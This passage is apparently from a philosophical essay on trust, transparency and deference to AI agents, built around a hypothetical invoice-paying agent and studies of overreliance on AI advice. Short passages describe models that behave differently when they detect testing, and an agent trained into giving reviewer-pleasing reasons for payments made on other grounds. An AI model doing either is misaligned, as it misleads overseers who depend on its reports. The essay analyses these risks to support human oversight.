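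Koskinen illustrates the danger with an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, brightly coloured patch that anyone can print. When the patch appears in a photograph, image classifiers label the photograph a toaster, whatever else is in it. The reason isn't entirely clear. A scientist whose classifier labelled a seagull a toaster would probably notice, but might well miss a subtler error. Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek accurately describe how scientists use opaque systems. She objects that they don't distinguish trust from reliance and say nothing about who is responsible.

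One could answer that human minds are opaque too, but Koskinen replies that science doesn't accept a researcher's hidden thought processes as a justification. A chemist may get an idea in a dream, but she has to support it with evidence that others can examine. When a claim comes from an opaque classifier, the classifier's output may be the only support for it. Koskinen therefore sees no problem when an AI system merely suggests a hypothesis and scientists justify it by other means.

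That exception limits how far her argument applies outside science. A purchase order can justify many of the payment agent's refusals, whatever happened inside the network. Her worry does apply where no such document exists, for example if the agent withholds a payment because the invoice "looks suspicious". Ezio Di Nucci (2025) points out in *Trusting Experts?* that even reliable advice may be of little use in policy-making if nobody knows the reasons for it, because opponents can easily contest it.

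### Whether companies can answer for opaque systems

Someone can probably take full responsibility for a system without fully understanding it, although Koskinen assumes otherwise. For example, a company that sells a drug with an unknown mechanism can still answer for testing it honestly, warning of side effects, withdrawing it if it proves harmful and compensating the people it injures. AI developers and the businesses that deploy their systems could accept the same duties. Durán and Pozzi cite Sutrop's view that people who say they trust an AI system are really trusting its designers and developers. If so, people who rely on an opaque system do have someone to hold responsible.

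This reply succeeds for some purposes. A company can be responsible for its decision to release a system even if it cannot explain each output, just as an employer is responsible for staff whose minds it cannot read. If the vendor promises in its contract to refund every wrong payment, the manager gains a good reason to rely on the agent, and the vendor has a reason to test it properly.

The rejoinder is weaker where people need the explanation itself. A scientist can't learn from a refund whether to believe a classifier's result, and the vendor can't learn from it what to repair. Engineers can usually work out why a bridge collapsed and build the next one differently, but the developers of a deep network may only be able to train it further and test it again. Compensation is also a poor remedy for a cancer patient who was diagnosed too late.

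If someone is held responsible for an AI system, people still have to decide whether to trust that person. When one party uses an AI system on another, Shen splits the problem into three parts: the first party's judgment of the system, the second party's judgment of it, and the parties' judgments of each other. A vendor may think its agent is both accurate and fair, while a customer who has seen different evidence agrees only that it is accurate. If the vendor has fixed how much the agent does without supervision, the customer can only accept the product as it is or reject it. Durán and Pozzi report that some scholars fear talk of trusting AI will make it easier for developers to shift responsibility onto their systems.

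In the finance office, the developer could blame the vendor's instructions for a wrong payment, the vendor could blame the manager's settings, and the manager could blame the model. A promise of accountability is worth little to her unless the contract settles who pays when nobody can tell which of them was at fault. A supplier the agent wrongly refuses to pay is not a party to that contract, so he has to complain to her company.

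## Whether checking drives out trust

After enough complaints from unpaid suppliers, the finance manager might start reading the agent's log every morning. Philosophers have given two reasons to think she would lose something by doing this. The first is a conceptual claim that trusting means no longer checking, so a manager who checks doesn't trust. The second is a causal claim that people who must constantly justify themselves to outsiders do worse work or become less honest about it. Either claim could be true without the other.

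### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen holds that to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. Most people walk along a pavement without wondering whether it will hold them, but in a muddy field full of gopher holes, they examine the ground before each step. They rely on the ground in both places, but on Nguyen's account they trust it only on the pavement. The attitude combines a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will perform with a disposition to turn aside doubts about accepting this. Evidence that would normally count against the thing's reliability may therefore be too weak to make someone who trusts it start questioning it again.

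A novice climber may know that modern ropes don't break in normal use and still worry about the rope halfway up a wall. Nguyen describes a training method in which climbers repeatedly jump off a little above their last anchor point until they are bored. They already had good evidence that the rope would hold, but the practice lets them forget about it and concentrate on the climb. Nguyen thinks people with limited attention have to trust in this way, because they couldn't function if they kept questioning their own memories. He offers it as one form of trust, alongside others that involve good will or commitment.

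Trust in his sense differs from reliance on unchecked discretion, because we can trust the ground, which has no discretion. A manager who keeps worrying about an agent but is too busy to read its log leaves its discretion unchecked, but she doesn't trust it in his sense.

### Explanations and monitoring

*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) applies a similar idea to physicians who use AI systems for diagnosis. It adopts the view that trust is "anti-monitoring", so a physician who relies on a system trusts it more the less she monitors it. Monitoring includes anything she does to validate the system's output, such as discussing it with colleagues or checking the training data for biases.

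Low monitoring isn't good in itself. Ferrario and Loi compare four physicians:

- A well-trained physician has used the system many times, knows its error patterns and now hardly checks it.
- An enthusiast hardly checks it either, but only because colleagues praised it or its interface is pleasant to use.
- A careful physician has good grounds for thinking the system useful, but supervises it to catch obvious errors.
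- A sceptic started the job a few days ago, has no opinion of the system yet and checks it closely.

Only the well-trained physician has the kind of trust that Ferrario and Loi recommend. She justifiably believes that the system is reliable, its reliability helped cause that belief, and the belief causes her to monitor the system less.

This gives them a way to assess the common claim that explanations increase trust in AI. An explanation does so only if it helps justify the belief that the system is reliable, and that belief then leads to less monitoring. They doubt that explanations do this for physicians, because tests can establish a system's reliability without explanations, as trials do for medicines, and a physician who studies an explanation is monitoring the system.

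Ferrario and Loi give the example of a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about whether a patient has skin cancer. He hesitates to overrule the system because it is more accurate on average than physicians with his experience. He then uses a tool that highlights the parts of the image that contributed most to the system's answer, sees that they are far from the lesion, and decides to follow his own judgement. The explanation makes him trust the system less in this case, but it gives the patient a reason to trust the dermatologist and the system as a pair, because he can catch some of the system's mistakes. Ferrario and Loi conclude that the public can trust AI only if it can trust the users of AI not to trust it completely. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave it to experiments to show what people actually do with explanations.

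### A log that nobody opens

If trust means not checking, the manager doesn't trust the agent with any payment she examines. This is true by definition, so it gives her no reason to stop examining payments. The dermatologist trusted his system less after looking at the explanation, and his patient was better off.

Nguyen's account, like Mayer and colleagues' definition, allows a person to trust someone or something she could check. He treats trust as a disposition, which can survive occasional questioning. A person who trusts a friend's knowledge of films may doubt what the friend says about one film's cast and still believe the rest. A scientist who studies the failings of human memory still trusts her own as long as she acts on what she remembers, such as the time of a doctor's appointment. Similarly, a manager who audits the agent every three months can trust it between audits if she can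 stop wondering about each payment.

Ferrario and Loi go further and make the freedom to check part of what they call warranted trust. They describe a physician who has read about a system's good test results and wants to supervise it but isn't free to. He monitors the system very little, but not because he believes in it, so he doesn't have warranted trust. A manager whose vendor gives her no log is in a similar position. Leaving a log unopened can show trust only if she could have opened it, so a vendor can't use the conceptual claim to justify withholding one.

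### How the demand for reasons changes conduct

The causal claim is more troubling, because even a record nobody opens might do damage. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen imagines a London covered in security cameras whose recordings hardly anyone watches until the police investigate a crime. The cameras still put pressure on people, because somebody could look at the recordings at any time.

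Nguyen develops a criticism that Onora O'Neill made in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She argued that people who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth". Employers write bland references that tell the reader nothing, and official reports play down sensitive information. The public then has more documents but less reason to believe them. Nguyen calls this the deception argument and reads it as concerning only what people put on record. For example, a doctor who acts on trained instinct still gives the treatment she thinks best, then invents a reason that fits the official criteria.

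Nguyen thinks transparency can also change the treatment. He calls this the epistemic intrusion argument:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Many of the experts' actual reasons are not available to non-experts.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer justifications that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts what experts do as well as what they say.

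The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Only people with the right training can assess some reasons, like those of Hardwig's cardiologist. Other reasons are hard to put into words at all. A skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby needs immediate attention from the combination of its skin tone, movement and eye contact. She would have to think like a beginner if she could act only on reasons she can write down.

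How far the distortion goes depends partly on how well outsiders can check. Experts can deceive overseers who see only the experts' own paperwork, but not those who have independent figures. Members of Congress once accused the National Endowment for the Arts, an American funding agency, of mishandling money because the plays it supported did badly at the box office. Ticket sales were public, so the agency couldn't invent better ones. Nguyen says that an agency in this position could choose the best plays from among those that will sell reasonably well. It would be worse if its staff started choosing plays for their ticket sales. Something like this seems to have happened in American law schools. Research by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, which Nguyen cites, found that administrators at first weighed a magazine's rankings against other values, but within a decade most had apparently made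 the rankings their main goal.

His intimate reasons argument applies the same thought to communities, whose members may have reasons that outsiders can't fully appreciate without having shared their experiences. He describes a university that set up a support programme for LGBTQ+ students and staffed it with members and allies of that community. The staff wanted to create spaces that only those students could use, but they needed approval from university administrators, who gave more weight to avoiding a discriminatory practice. Nguyen believes the administrators didn't fully appreciate the reasons for such spaces, because most of them had never experienced anti-LGBTQ+ harassment. But they may have appreciated those reasons and still thought the objection to discrimination was stronger, so an overseer's disagreement doesn't necessarily show a failure to understand. Nguyen offers the argument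 only as a sketch.

### The charity that spends too little on itself

His most useful example for judging the causal claim comes from charities. Charity Navigator, the most famous charity monitor, audits charities extensively so that donors can avoid inefficient or corrupt ones. For much of its existence it relied on one key measure, overhead, which is the donated money a charity spends internally on things like administration, staff and premises. Higher overhead meant a worse score. Many donors used the scores, so charities cut internal costs to compete. Past a certain point, the cuts made charities less effective, because they were trying to run on tiny budgets with too few workers.

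Suppose two charities each receive 1 million euros to build wells that cost 10,000 euros each. The first spends 5% on overhead and builds 95 wells, but it employs nobody to maintain them and 45 soon break. The second spends 25% on overhead and builds 75 wells, and its engineers keep them all running. If charities are scored on overhead, the first gets the better score even though it has 50 working wells and the second has 75.

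A charity's audited overhead figures can be accurate and still be a poor measure of the charity. Donors are right to care about waste, but the best charity is the one that does the most good, which is much harder to measure than overhead. Nguyen argues that non-experts choose poor measures because they lack expertise. Anyone can see whether a bridge has fallen down, but many activities have no test that is both reliable and obvious to outsiders.

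The harm in this example came from ranking charities by a single poor number, so it doesn't show that checking in general does damage. Auditors who went to see the wells would have rewarded the right charity. Nguyen deliberately chose cases that show transparency at its most intrusive, and he doesn't estimate how much fraud the same audits prevented. He does object that if better auditors use expert judgement, the public has to trust them instead. That is a real drawback, but the charity would at least keep its engineers.

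### Whether the damage carries over to AI agents

The invoice agent presumably has no privacy or professional pride that checking could harm. An unread log won't make it anxious, but it might act differently if it can recognise signs that someone is testing it, as some language models can.

The people who work with the agent, however, may be less candid when they know it keeps a record. A warehouse clerk might previously have told the finance office by phone that half a delivery was damp, but that he had accepted it as a favour to a good supplier. If he knows that the agent stores every message, he may write only "goods received". The manager would then know less about the delivery, even with a fuller log.

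O'Neill's problem could also return through the way developers select their systems. Suppose a vendor trains ten versions of the agent and asks reviewers to grade the reasons in their logs. The reviewers give high marks to "goods received, price matches the order" and low marks to "resembles earlier invoices", even when the second reason is the true one. The vendor keeps the versions with the best marks, trains them further and repeats the process. A version can score well by writing as if it had checked the delivery, whether or not it did. The vendor could end up with an agent that gives reasons that reviewers like for payments it made on other grounds, even if nobody intended to deceive. This is only an argument about incentives, and experiments on training and stated reasoning are needed to show how often it happens.

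Charity Navigator's mistake would also be easy to repeat. If buyers compared agents by the percentage of payments that come with a stated reason, vendors would compete to reach 100%, and the easiest way to do that is to attach a stock sentence to every payment.

A vendor can reduce these risks by grading the payments against delivery notes instead of grading the sentences. But a company may also want the agent to act only on reasons that people can follow, and this could make it worse at its job. Suppose the company lets the agent hold back an invoice only if it can point to a discrepancy that a layperson would recognise, such as a wrong price. Perhaps 80 of every 100 forged invoices contain one. The agent might detect another 15 from a subtle combination of wording, timing and layout that nobody could put into words, but the rule would force it to pay them. If those 15 average 4,000 euros,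 the rule costs the company 60,000 euros for every 100 forgeries. In return, an honest supplier whose invoice is held back gets a reason he can dispute.

It is hard to measure how much such a rule hampers human experts, because nobody can watch the same paediatrician treat the same baby with and without the paperwork. With software, the company can run the agent on last year's invoices with and without the rule and count how many known forgeries it catches each time. The company could also choose a milder rule, under which an unexplained suspicion is enough for a clerk to phone the supplier but not enough to refuse payment.

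### Suspicion of the powerful

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that people in power should face as much scrutiny as possible. In a passage Nguyen quotes, Bentham wrote that in framing laws "suspicion cannot possibly be carried to too high a pitch", and that lawmakers should presume everyone disposed to be guilty. He believed that power corrupts officials, so the public can protect itself only by constantly watching what they do. Nguyen agrees that this is a good reason for transparency in politics, but thinks Bentham overlooked its drawbacks.

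Nguyen argues that surveillance is most justified when the people being watched are likely to be corrupt or biased and their overseers are careful and well-intentioned. It does most harm when skilled, good-hearted people answer to overseers who are thoughtless or ignorant of the work. He thinks some AI developers need scrutiny, such as those behind COMPAS, a system that predicts how likely defendants are to reoffend. They had to decide whether to use data about people's social and economic status, which makes the predictions more accurate but seems to violate equality under the law. Experts in machine learning are not experts in fairness, so outsiders who examine this decision may understand the relevant issues better than the developers who made it.

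Nguyen concludes that people need both trust and transparency, and that the tension between them has no neat solution. Relying only on trust would let corruption and bias go unnoticed, but relying only on transparency would prevent experts from using their expertise. He would inspect experts' work occasionally for serious corruption or bias rather than investigating them constantly, and he prefers overseers who understand the work. But the closer overseers are to the people they oversee, the less reason the public has to trust them.

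His case against constant investigation depends largely on its effects on people, so the case is much weaker against recording everything an AI agent does. It still counts against storing every remark that clerks and suppliers make to the agent, and against rewarding the agent for reasons that merely sound good. Bentham's suspicion is far more appropriate for the vendor than for a paediatrician, because the vendor has money at stake and knows things about its product that its customers can't easily find out.

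## The argument that inspectability without trust yields only unexamined deference

Suppose the finance manager persuades her vendor to record everything the agent does. She receives 1,000 log entries a day and opens none of them. She has never compared the agent's decisions with her own, but she lets the payments go through. She accepts the agent's judgement just as she would without a log, and she has no more reason than before to think that judgement is good.

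Her case suggests a general argument:

1. People learn from a record only if they read and understand it.
2. Nobody can read everything.
3. To decide what to leave unread, a person has to judge how trustworthy the source is.
4. If she leaves things unread without making that judgement, her deference is unexamined.
5. Inspectability without trust therefore yields only unexamined deference.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several writers defend its first two premises, and some come close to defending the third, but none of them draws the conclusion.

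### Reading, understanding and choosing what to skip

O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), uses medical consent forms to show that access to a document is not enough. Doctors have to give patients complex paperwork, which they sign although they often cannot understand it. The signature protects the doctors from liability but doesn't help the patients judge them. O'Neill thinks a simplified, honest account might earn the doctors more trust, though it would not meet the official standard. The British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency* similarly describes transparency as "only a matter of putting content in the public domain", where many people cannot understand or assess it.

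O'Neill also observes that public trust declined during the same 20 or 30 years that institutions strengthened accountability. This is weak evidence that accountability fails, because much else changed in those decades. The evidence of decline also comes from opinion polls, and she herself argues that polls about trust reveal little about who deserves it.

The records of AI agents can be harder to follow than a consent form. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a reviewer may have to piece together an agent's written reasoning and plans, the tools it chose, the instructions it gave them, and its exchanges with other programs. This material piles up quickly in several places, some of which may change or disappear before anyone reviews them.

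Hardwig's point that nobody has time to check the evidence for all their beliefs applies even more to AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) mentions agents that work at superhuman speed and interact with other agents and subagents. Trying to read everything may not help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster than people can review them. Constant requests for approval tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, and they may eventually lose the skills they need for checking. These problems may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

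The third premise also looks plausible at first. Suppose the manager has time to read 30 entries a day. If she reads the 30 largest payments, she is assuming that mistakes on the small ones won't add up to much. If she reads the 30 that the agent marked as doubtful, she is trusting it to flag the entries where it is likely to be wrong. Either way, she has made a judgment about the agent before reading any entries.

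### Trust without inspectability

This argument is about someone who could examine a source but has never judged whether it deserves trust. It is easy to confuse with the claim that trust without inspectability is deference, which is about someone who trusts a source she cannot examine. That claim is true in an obvious sense, but such deference can rest on good evidence that the source is competent, as it does for Hardwig's heart patient.

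*The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) describes a recruiter whose firm uses an AI system, trained on past hiring records, to predict which applicants will be "high performers". She can overrule its ranking whenever she likes, but she has never examined the data or asked what "high performer" ought to mean. Walton, who founded a company that builds AI systems for small businesses, argues in this preprint that the recruiter controls the decision but has not exercised judgement over the standard behind it.

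| | Someone has assessed its trustworthiness | Nobody has assessed its trustworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can inspect it | The manager compares a month of the agent's decisions with her own and can still open the log | Walton's recruiter can question any ranking but has never examined the standard behind it |
| People cannot inspect it | A patient takes a drug whose mechanism nobody knows, because it did well in clinical trials | A company installs an agent that keeps no log, because a competitor has one |

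The difference affects what people should ask for. If the vendor gave a log to the company that copied its competitor, the company could look at the agent's decisions but would still have assessed nothing. It would learn more from a month of comparisons, even if the vendor kept all the agent's workings secret.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with her own reasons when she defers. Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) adapts Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. On this view, if a person takes someone as an authority on a question, the authority's belief replaces that person's other reasons and "is not simply added to them".

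The main argument for this view is based on track records. If a cardiologist is right about hearts more often than her patient, he can match her success by always following her judgment, and he will usually do worse if he sometimes follows his own hunches instead.

One objection is that authorities don't know everything. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who once trained as a pilot. After careful calculations, Bocheński planned to pass a point on his route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to take a different route at 5,500 feet, and flew off without explaining why. Bocheński followed, but the instructor may never have considered his student's reasons, which may have been good. Jäger thinks people can be right to replace their own reasons with an authority's view if they are clueless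 about the subject and know the authority is highly reliable. In other cases, they should give the authority's view special weight but still consider their own reasons.

The two views can lead to different actions even when both favour siding with the authority. Suppose that the agent decides 90% of 1,000 difficult invoices correctly, the manager's first impression is correct on 70% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated.

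| | Invoices | Agent is right | Agent is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager agrees with the agent | 660 | 630 (95%) | 30 |
| Manager disagrees with the agent | 340 | 270 (79%) | 70 |

If she replaces her impressions with the agent's decisions, she will be 90% confident in each one. If she weighs the two, she should still side with the agent when they disagree, but she will also know where to look for its mistakes, because 70 of its 100 errors are among the 340 invoices on which they disagree. But she has to look at every invoice to form an impression, which takes nearly three hours at ten seconds each. Zagzebski, who says that replacing one's reasons does not require ignoring them, might allow this use of a disagreement.

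More importantly, even Zagzebski doesn't defend unexamined deference. She thinks people are justified in taking someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out themselves. So someone who sets aside all her own reasons about an invoice may have examined the agent carefully beforehand.

Philosophers also dispute whether software can be an authority at all. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that it can be a source of authority whether or not it counts as an expert. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees that some AI systems may qualify, but worries that people will assume a successful system has already taken their own reasons into account. He wants people to defer by default to a system with demonstrated reliability, and to withhold or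 revisit their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The manager should therefore hesitate if, for example, the agent keeps underpaying one supplier or a warehouse clerk has told her that half the goods were damp. When none of the four situations arises, Lange's rule is to defer. Although he presents his account as a way of weighing an AI system's outputs together with one's own reasons, in daily use it is close to Zagzebski's view with exceptions added. The manager will also miss some of those exceptions unless she can see what the agent has been doing.

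### When deference counts as examined

To examine a source, a person needs evidence that could have counted against it. The manager's month of comparisons provides such evidence, because frequent errors would have shown up. Learning that 5,000 other companies use the agent doesn't help, since they may never have checked it either. O'Neill makes this point about advertisements claiming that 50,000 people who eat a certain biscuit can't be wrong, replying that they "jolly well can".

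People can look for such evidence without being experts. Jäger reports Thomas Grundmann's suggestion that laypeople can check whether other authorities disagree, whether the authority has made a logical mistake, and whether the claim has false implications in other fields. A patient doesn't need a medical degree to reject a doctor's advice to take 4,000 pills a day. These checks may fail in a community whose supposed authorities all share the same false beliefs, since none of them will disagree.

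Examined deference can still be mistaken. A patient who asked to see Zholia Alemi's medical degree and believed it was real would have been wrong to defer to her, because the degree was forged.

An examination can also go out of date. Walton points out that a good track record makes deference more reasonable but also makes checking feel unnecessary. He cites Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle. A component repeatedly operated outside its tested limits and returned intact, and people took each return as confirmation that exceeding the limits was safe. The manager could make the same mistake if she let the agent handle larger and more unusual invoices because the last batch had caused no complaints.

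### Approval and understanding

Even if she reads the log, she may not be examining anything. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) distinguishes two things that language does when people delegate work. What he calls "cybernetic" language, such as "pass the salt", steers action and succeeds if the action happens. What he calls "epistemic" language, such as an explanation of a proof, conveys understanding and succeeds if it is accurate and the hearer can check that it is.

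Lumbroso worries about words that sound like an explanation but serve only to win approval. Suppose two coding agents each report that they settled a conflict between two versions of some code by keeping the newer one. One report may be a true account and the other may be whatever would prevent further questions, and nobody could tell which is which from the sentence alone. If a report adds that the older version still referred to a component that someone had removed, a reviewer can check whether it did.

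Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as approval that someone would have given whatever the content. A company that checks only whether somebody approved each payment cannot detect rubber stamps. If a manager had to click "approve" 1,000 times a day, the records would look the same whether she studied the payments or clicked without reading. The company could find out by slipping in a few obviously bad payments and seeing whether she approved them.

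Reasons also differ in how far others can test them. In Lumbroso's terms, a reason is legible if a third party can read it, contestable if the agent says what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the agent does. "Goods received, price matches the order" is legible. It becomes contestable if the agent adds that it would have refused to pay without a signed delivery note. The manager can verify it by giving the agent the same invoice without the note. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, similarly want agents to be able to state the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold.

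Lumbroso's paper is a proposal supported by examples from his own projects, and he has not yet measured whether such records improve oversight. His distinction supports the premise about reading and understanding, since a log can contain a reason for every payment and still give the reader nothing to check. But it casts doubt on the conclusion, because a reader who can check a reason doesn't have to trust its source. Lumbroso applies this to chains of agents that supervise other agents. People have to trust every intermediary that passes on an approval, but they can examine a recorded reason directly, as long as nobody has tampered with the record.

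### Looking before trusting

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the manager has to judge the agent before deciding what to leave unread. She could choose 30 entries a day at random and compare those payments with the delivery notes, which requires no opinion of the agent. After a month she would have an assessment that also bears on the entries she never opened, because any of them could have been chosen.

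A defender of the argument could reply that during that month she lets 970 unread payments through every day before she has assessed anything. But she could delay those payments until she has seen some results, or start with invoices under 100 euros. She can decide how many entries to sample based on how much error she could tolerate, rather than on how good she thinks the agent is. She still has to trust the warehouse to write honest delivery notes and the bank to provide a complete list of payments, but she doesn't have to trust the agent or its vendor.

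She could also ask an accountant to read the log. O'Neill says one purpose of audit is to give people without expertise indirect evidence about whom to trust, as when investors look for clean accounts or parents read a school's inspection report. The premise about reading is therefore too narrow, because the manager can learn from a log that somebody else has read. She still needs a reason to believe the accountant, or her deference to the accountant is unexamined too. Simplifying the findings for her can also introduce questionable assumptions. O'Neill notes that school league tables are easy to understand, but they treat exam marks in all subjects as equivalent, which many people doubt.

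In O'Neill's account, audit is also meant to give people an incentive to behave well, and even an unread log can do this. Suppose the vendor could save 20,000 euros a year by skipping its safety tests but would owe the manager's company 500,000 euros if she found out. Skipping the tests would not be worthwhile if the chance of discovery exceeded 4%. The manager then has some assurance without judging the vendor's character, though it would disappear if the vendor learned that nobody ever opened the log.

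Suspicious people are the clearest counterexample to the argument. Zagzebski contrasts the attitude "innocent until proven guilty" with "demonstrate your innocence". A manager who demanded proof of innocence from an agent might block every payment she had not checked. She would lose most of the benefit of having the agent, but she wouldn't be deferring to it. She might instead let small payments through because the bank's limit keeps her losses tolerable, without accepting the agent's judgement that the money is due. She would then be relying on the agent without trusting it, as Baier's customers rely on other shoppers after a poisoning.

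Outsiders can also learn from records without trusting the people who made the decisions. When judges in Virginia sentenced people for non-violent felonies, a ticked box showed whether a risk assessment had recommended an alternative punishment. The judges could follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a reason. Lumbroso uses the case to show that, without required reasons, nobody could audit the grounds for an individual choice. But he also reports that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found a pattern across many cases. At a given risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave White defendants. The researchers could establish this without trusting the judges, although they couldn't determine why a judge had chosen a particular sentence.

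The third premise therefore fails, because people can choose what to leave unread without first judging the source. The argument also fails to show that judging whether a source deserves trust means trusting it. The judgement may be negative, as when a manager finds forged entries and switches the agent off. The other premises support the weaker conclusion that someone who never uses a record and has no other assessment of its source defers without examination. Even in that case, "only" is too strong, because the record may restrain the vendor and gives the person a way to start assessing the agent. The manager who has never opened her log could begin by reading 30 entries chosen at random.

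## What people do when they are able to inspect

Reading 30 entries a day will help the finance manager only if she can tell the bad payments from the good ones. In many experiments on a similar task, researchers give people advice from an AI system, often with an explanation, and count how often people accept the advice when it is wrong. The participants are mostly paid online volunteers, who know less about the task than the manager knows about invoices and have less to lose. But the researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can measure overreliance directly, which a company can rarely do with its own staff.

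### Explanations and wrong advice

In early experiments where explanations seemed to help, the AI system was more accurate than the people using it. In one, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with a system that explained its answers, but the system was right 87% of the time by itself. People would have done better by accepting every answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed this pattern across the earlier studies they reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They then ran an experiment in which the system was only about as accurate as the people using it.

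Researchers recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. An AI system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the answer. The largest bonuses for the reviews went to people who got more than 90% right, so nobody could earn them by copying the system.

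On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when shown the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when also shown an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, the simplest explanations improved accuracy on the system's mistakes by about 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves and so learned to rely on the system less.

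Language models make the question more pressing because they explain almost everything, whether or not anyone asks. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, along with answers from an imaginary model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. This is how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

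| Shown with the answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The figures for wrong answers are high partly because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Comparing the rows is more useful. An explanation made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

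Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click. Some of this difference may be because careful people click more. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of sources that language models provide.

People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Kim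 and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Which display is best depends on how often the system is right. When Theta was right half the time, sources alone gave the most correct answers overall. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a model that was right 90% of the time, they would be correct 74% of the time with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would add the explanations, although its staff would accept more of the wrong answers. That might be sensible for trivia questions, but not for payments, where one accepted forgery can cost more than many needless checks.

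### Making mistakes easier to see

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people ignore explanations because checking one often takes about as much effort as doing the task without help. If so, explanations should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

In a study with 340 people, participants solved mazes that had four possible exits, with help from a simulated AI system that named the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the exit was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The highlighted route reduced overreliance on the system in large mazes, which take a long time to solve by hand, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones.

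The form of the explanation also mattered. Participants who got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighting, and about as many as people who had no explanation. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong exits. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

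These results differ from those of Bansal and colleagues because of what the explanations let people check. Anyone can confirm that a maze exit is correct by checking that the route reaches it without crossing a wall, but highlighted words in a beer review do not establish whether the review is positive overall. Kim's sources are like the maze route because they lead to facts that can settle the question.

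The mazes suited explanations unusually well because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. But if a payment agent wrongly treats goods as delivered, it will write "goods received, price matches the order", which looks just like a correct entry. To find the mistake, the manager has to get the delivery note, much as participants had to trace the written directions through the maze. Showing the invoice beside the delivery note in each entry, with any differences in red, would give her something closer to the highlighted route. The note would have to come directly from the warehouse, because the agent could repeat the mistake in a summary.

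Another way to reduce overreliance is to change when people see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) analysed the results of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

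When the system was wrong about the ingredient, people accepted its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it at once and 48% of the time if they had to pause or act first. For the full task, which included the replacement, the rate fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The prompts barely changed accuracy across all the meals. People found the right ingredient 56% of the time without them and 57% with them, compared with 42% for people who had no AI help. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the prompts made people reject some correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

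The results are more worrying for the meals that the system got wrong. People found the right ingredient in 49% of these meals without AI help, 27% with the prompts, and 8% with immediate suggestions. So a person who could have spotted a mistake alone may miss it after seeing a confident suggestion. The manager can partly protect herself by forming her own opinion from the invoice and the purchase order before she reads the agent's reason, though this would take her longer.

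### A coherent reason for a wrong verdict

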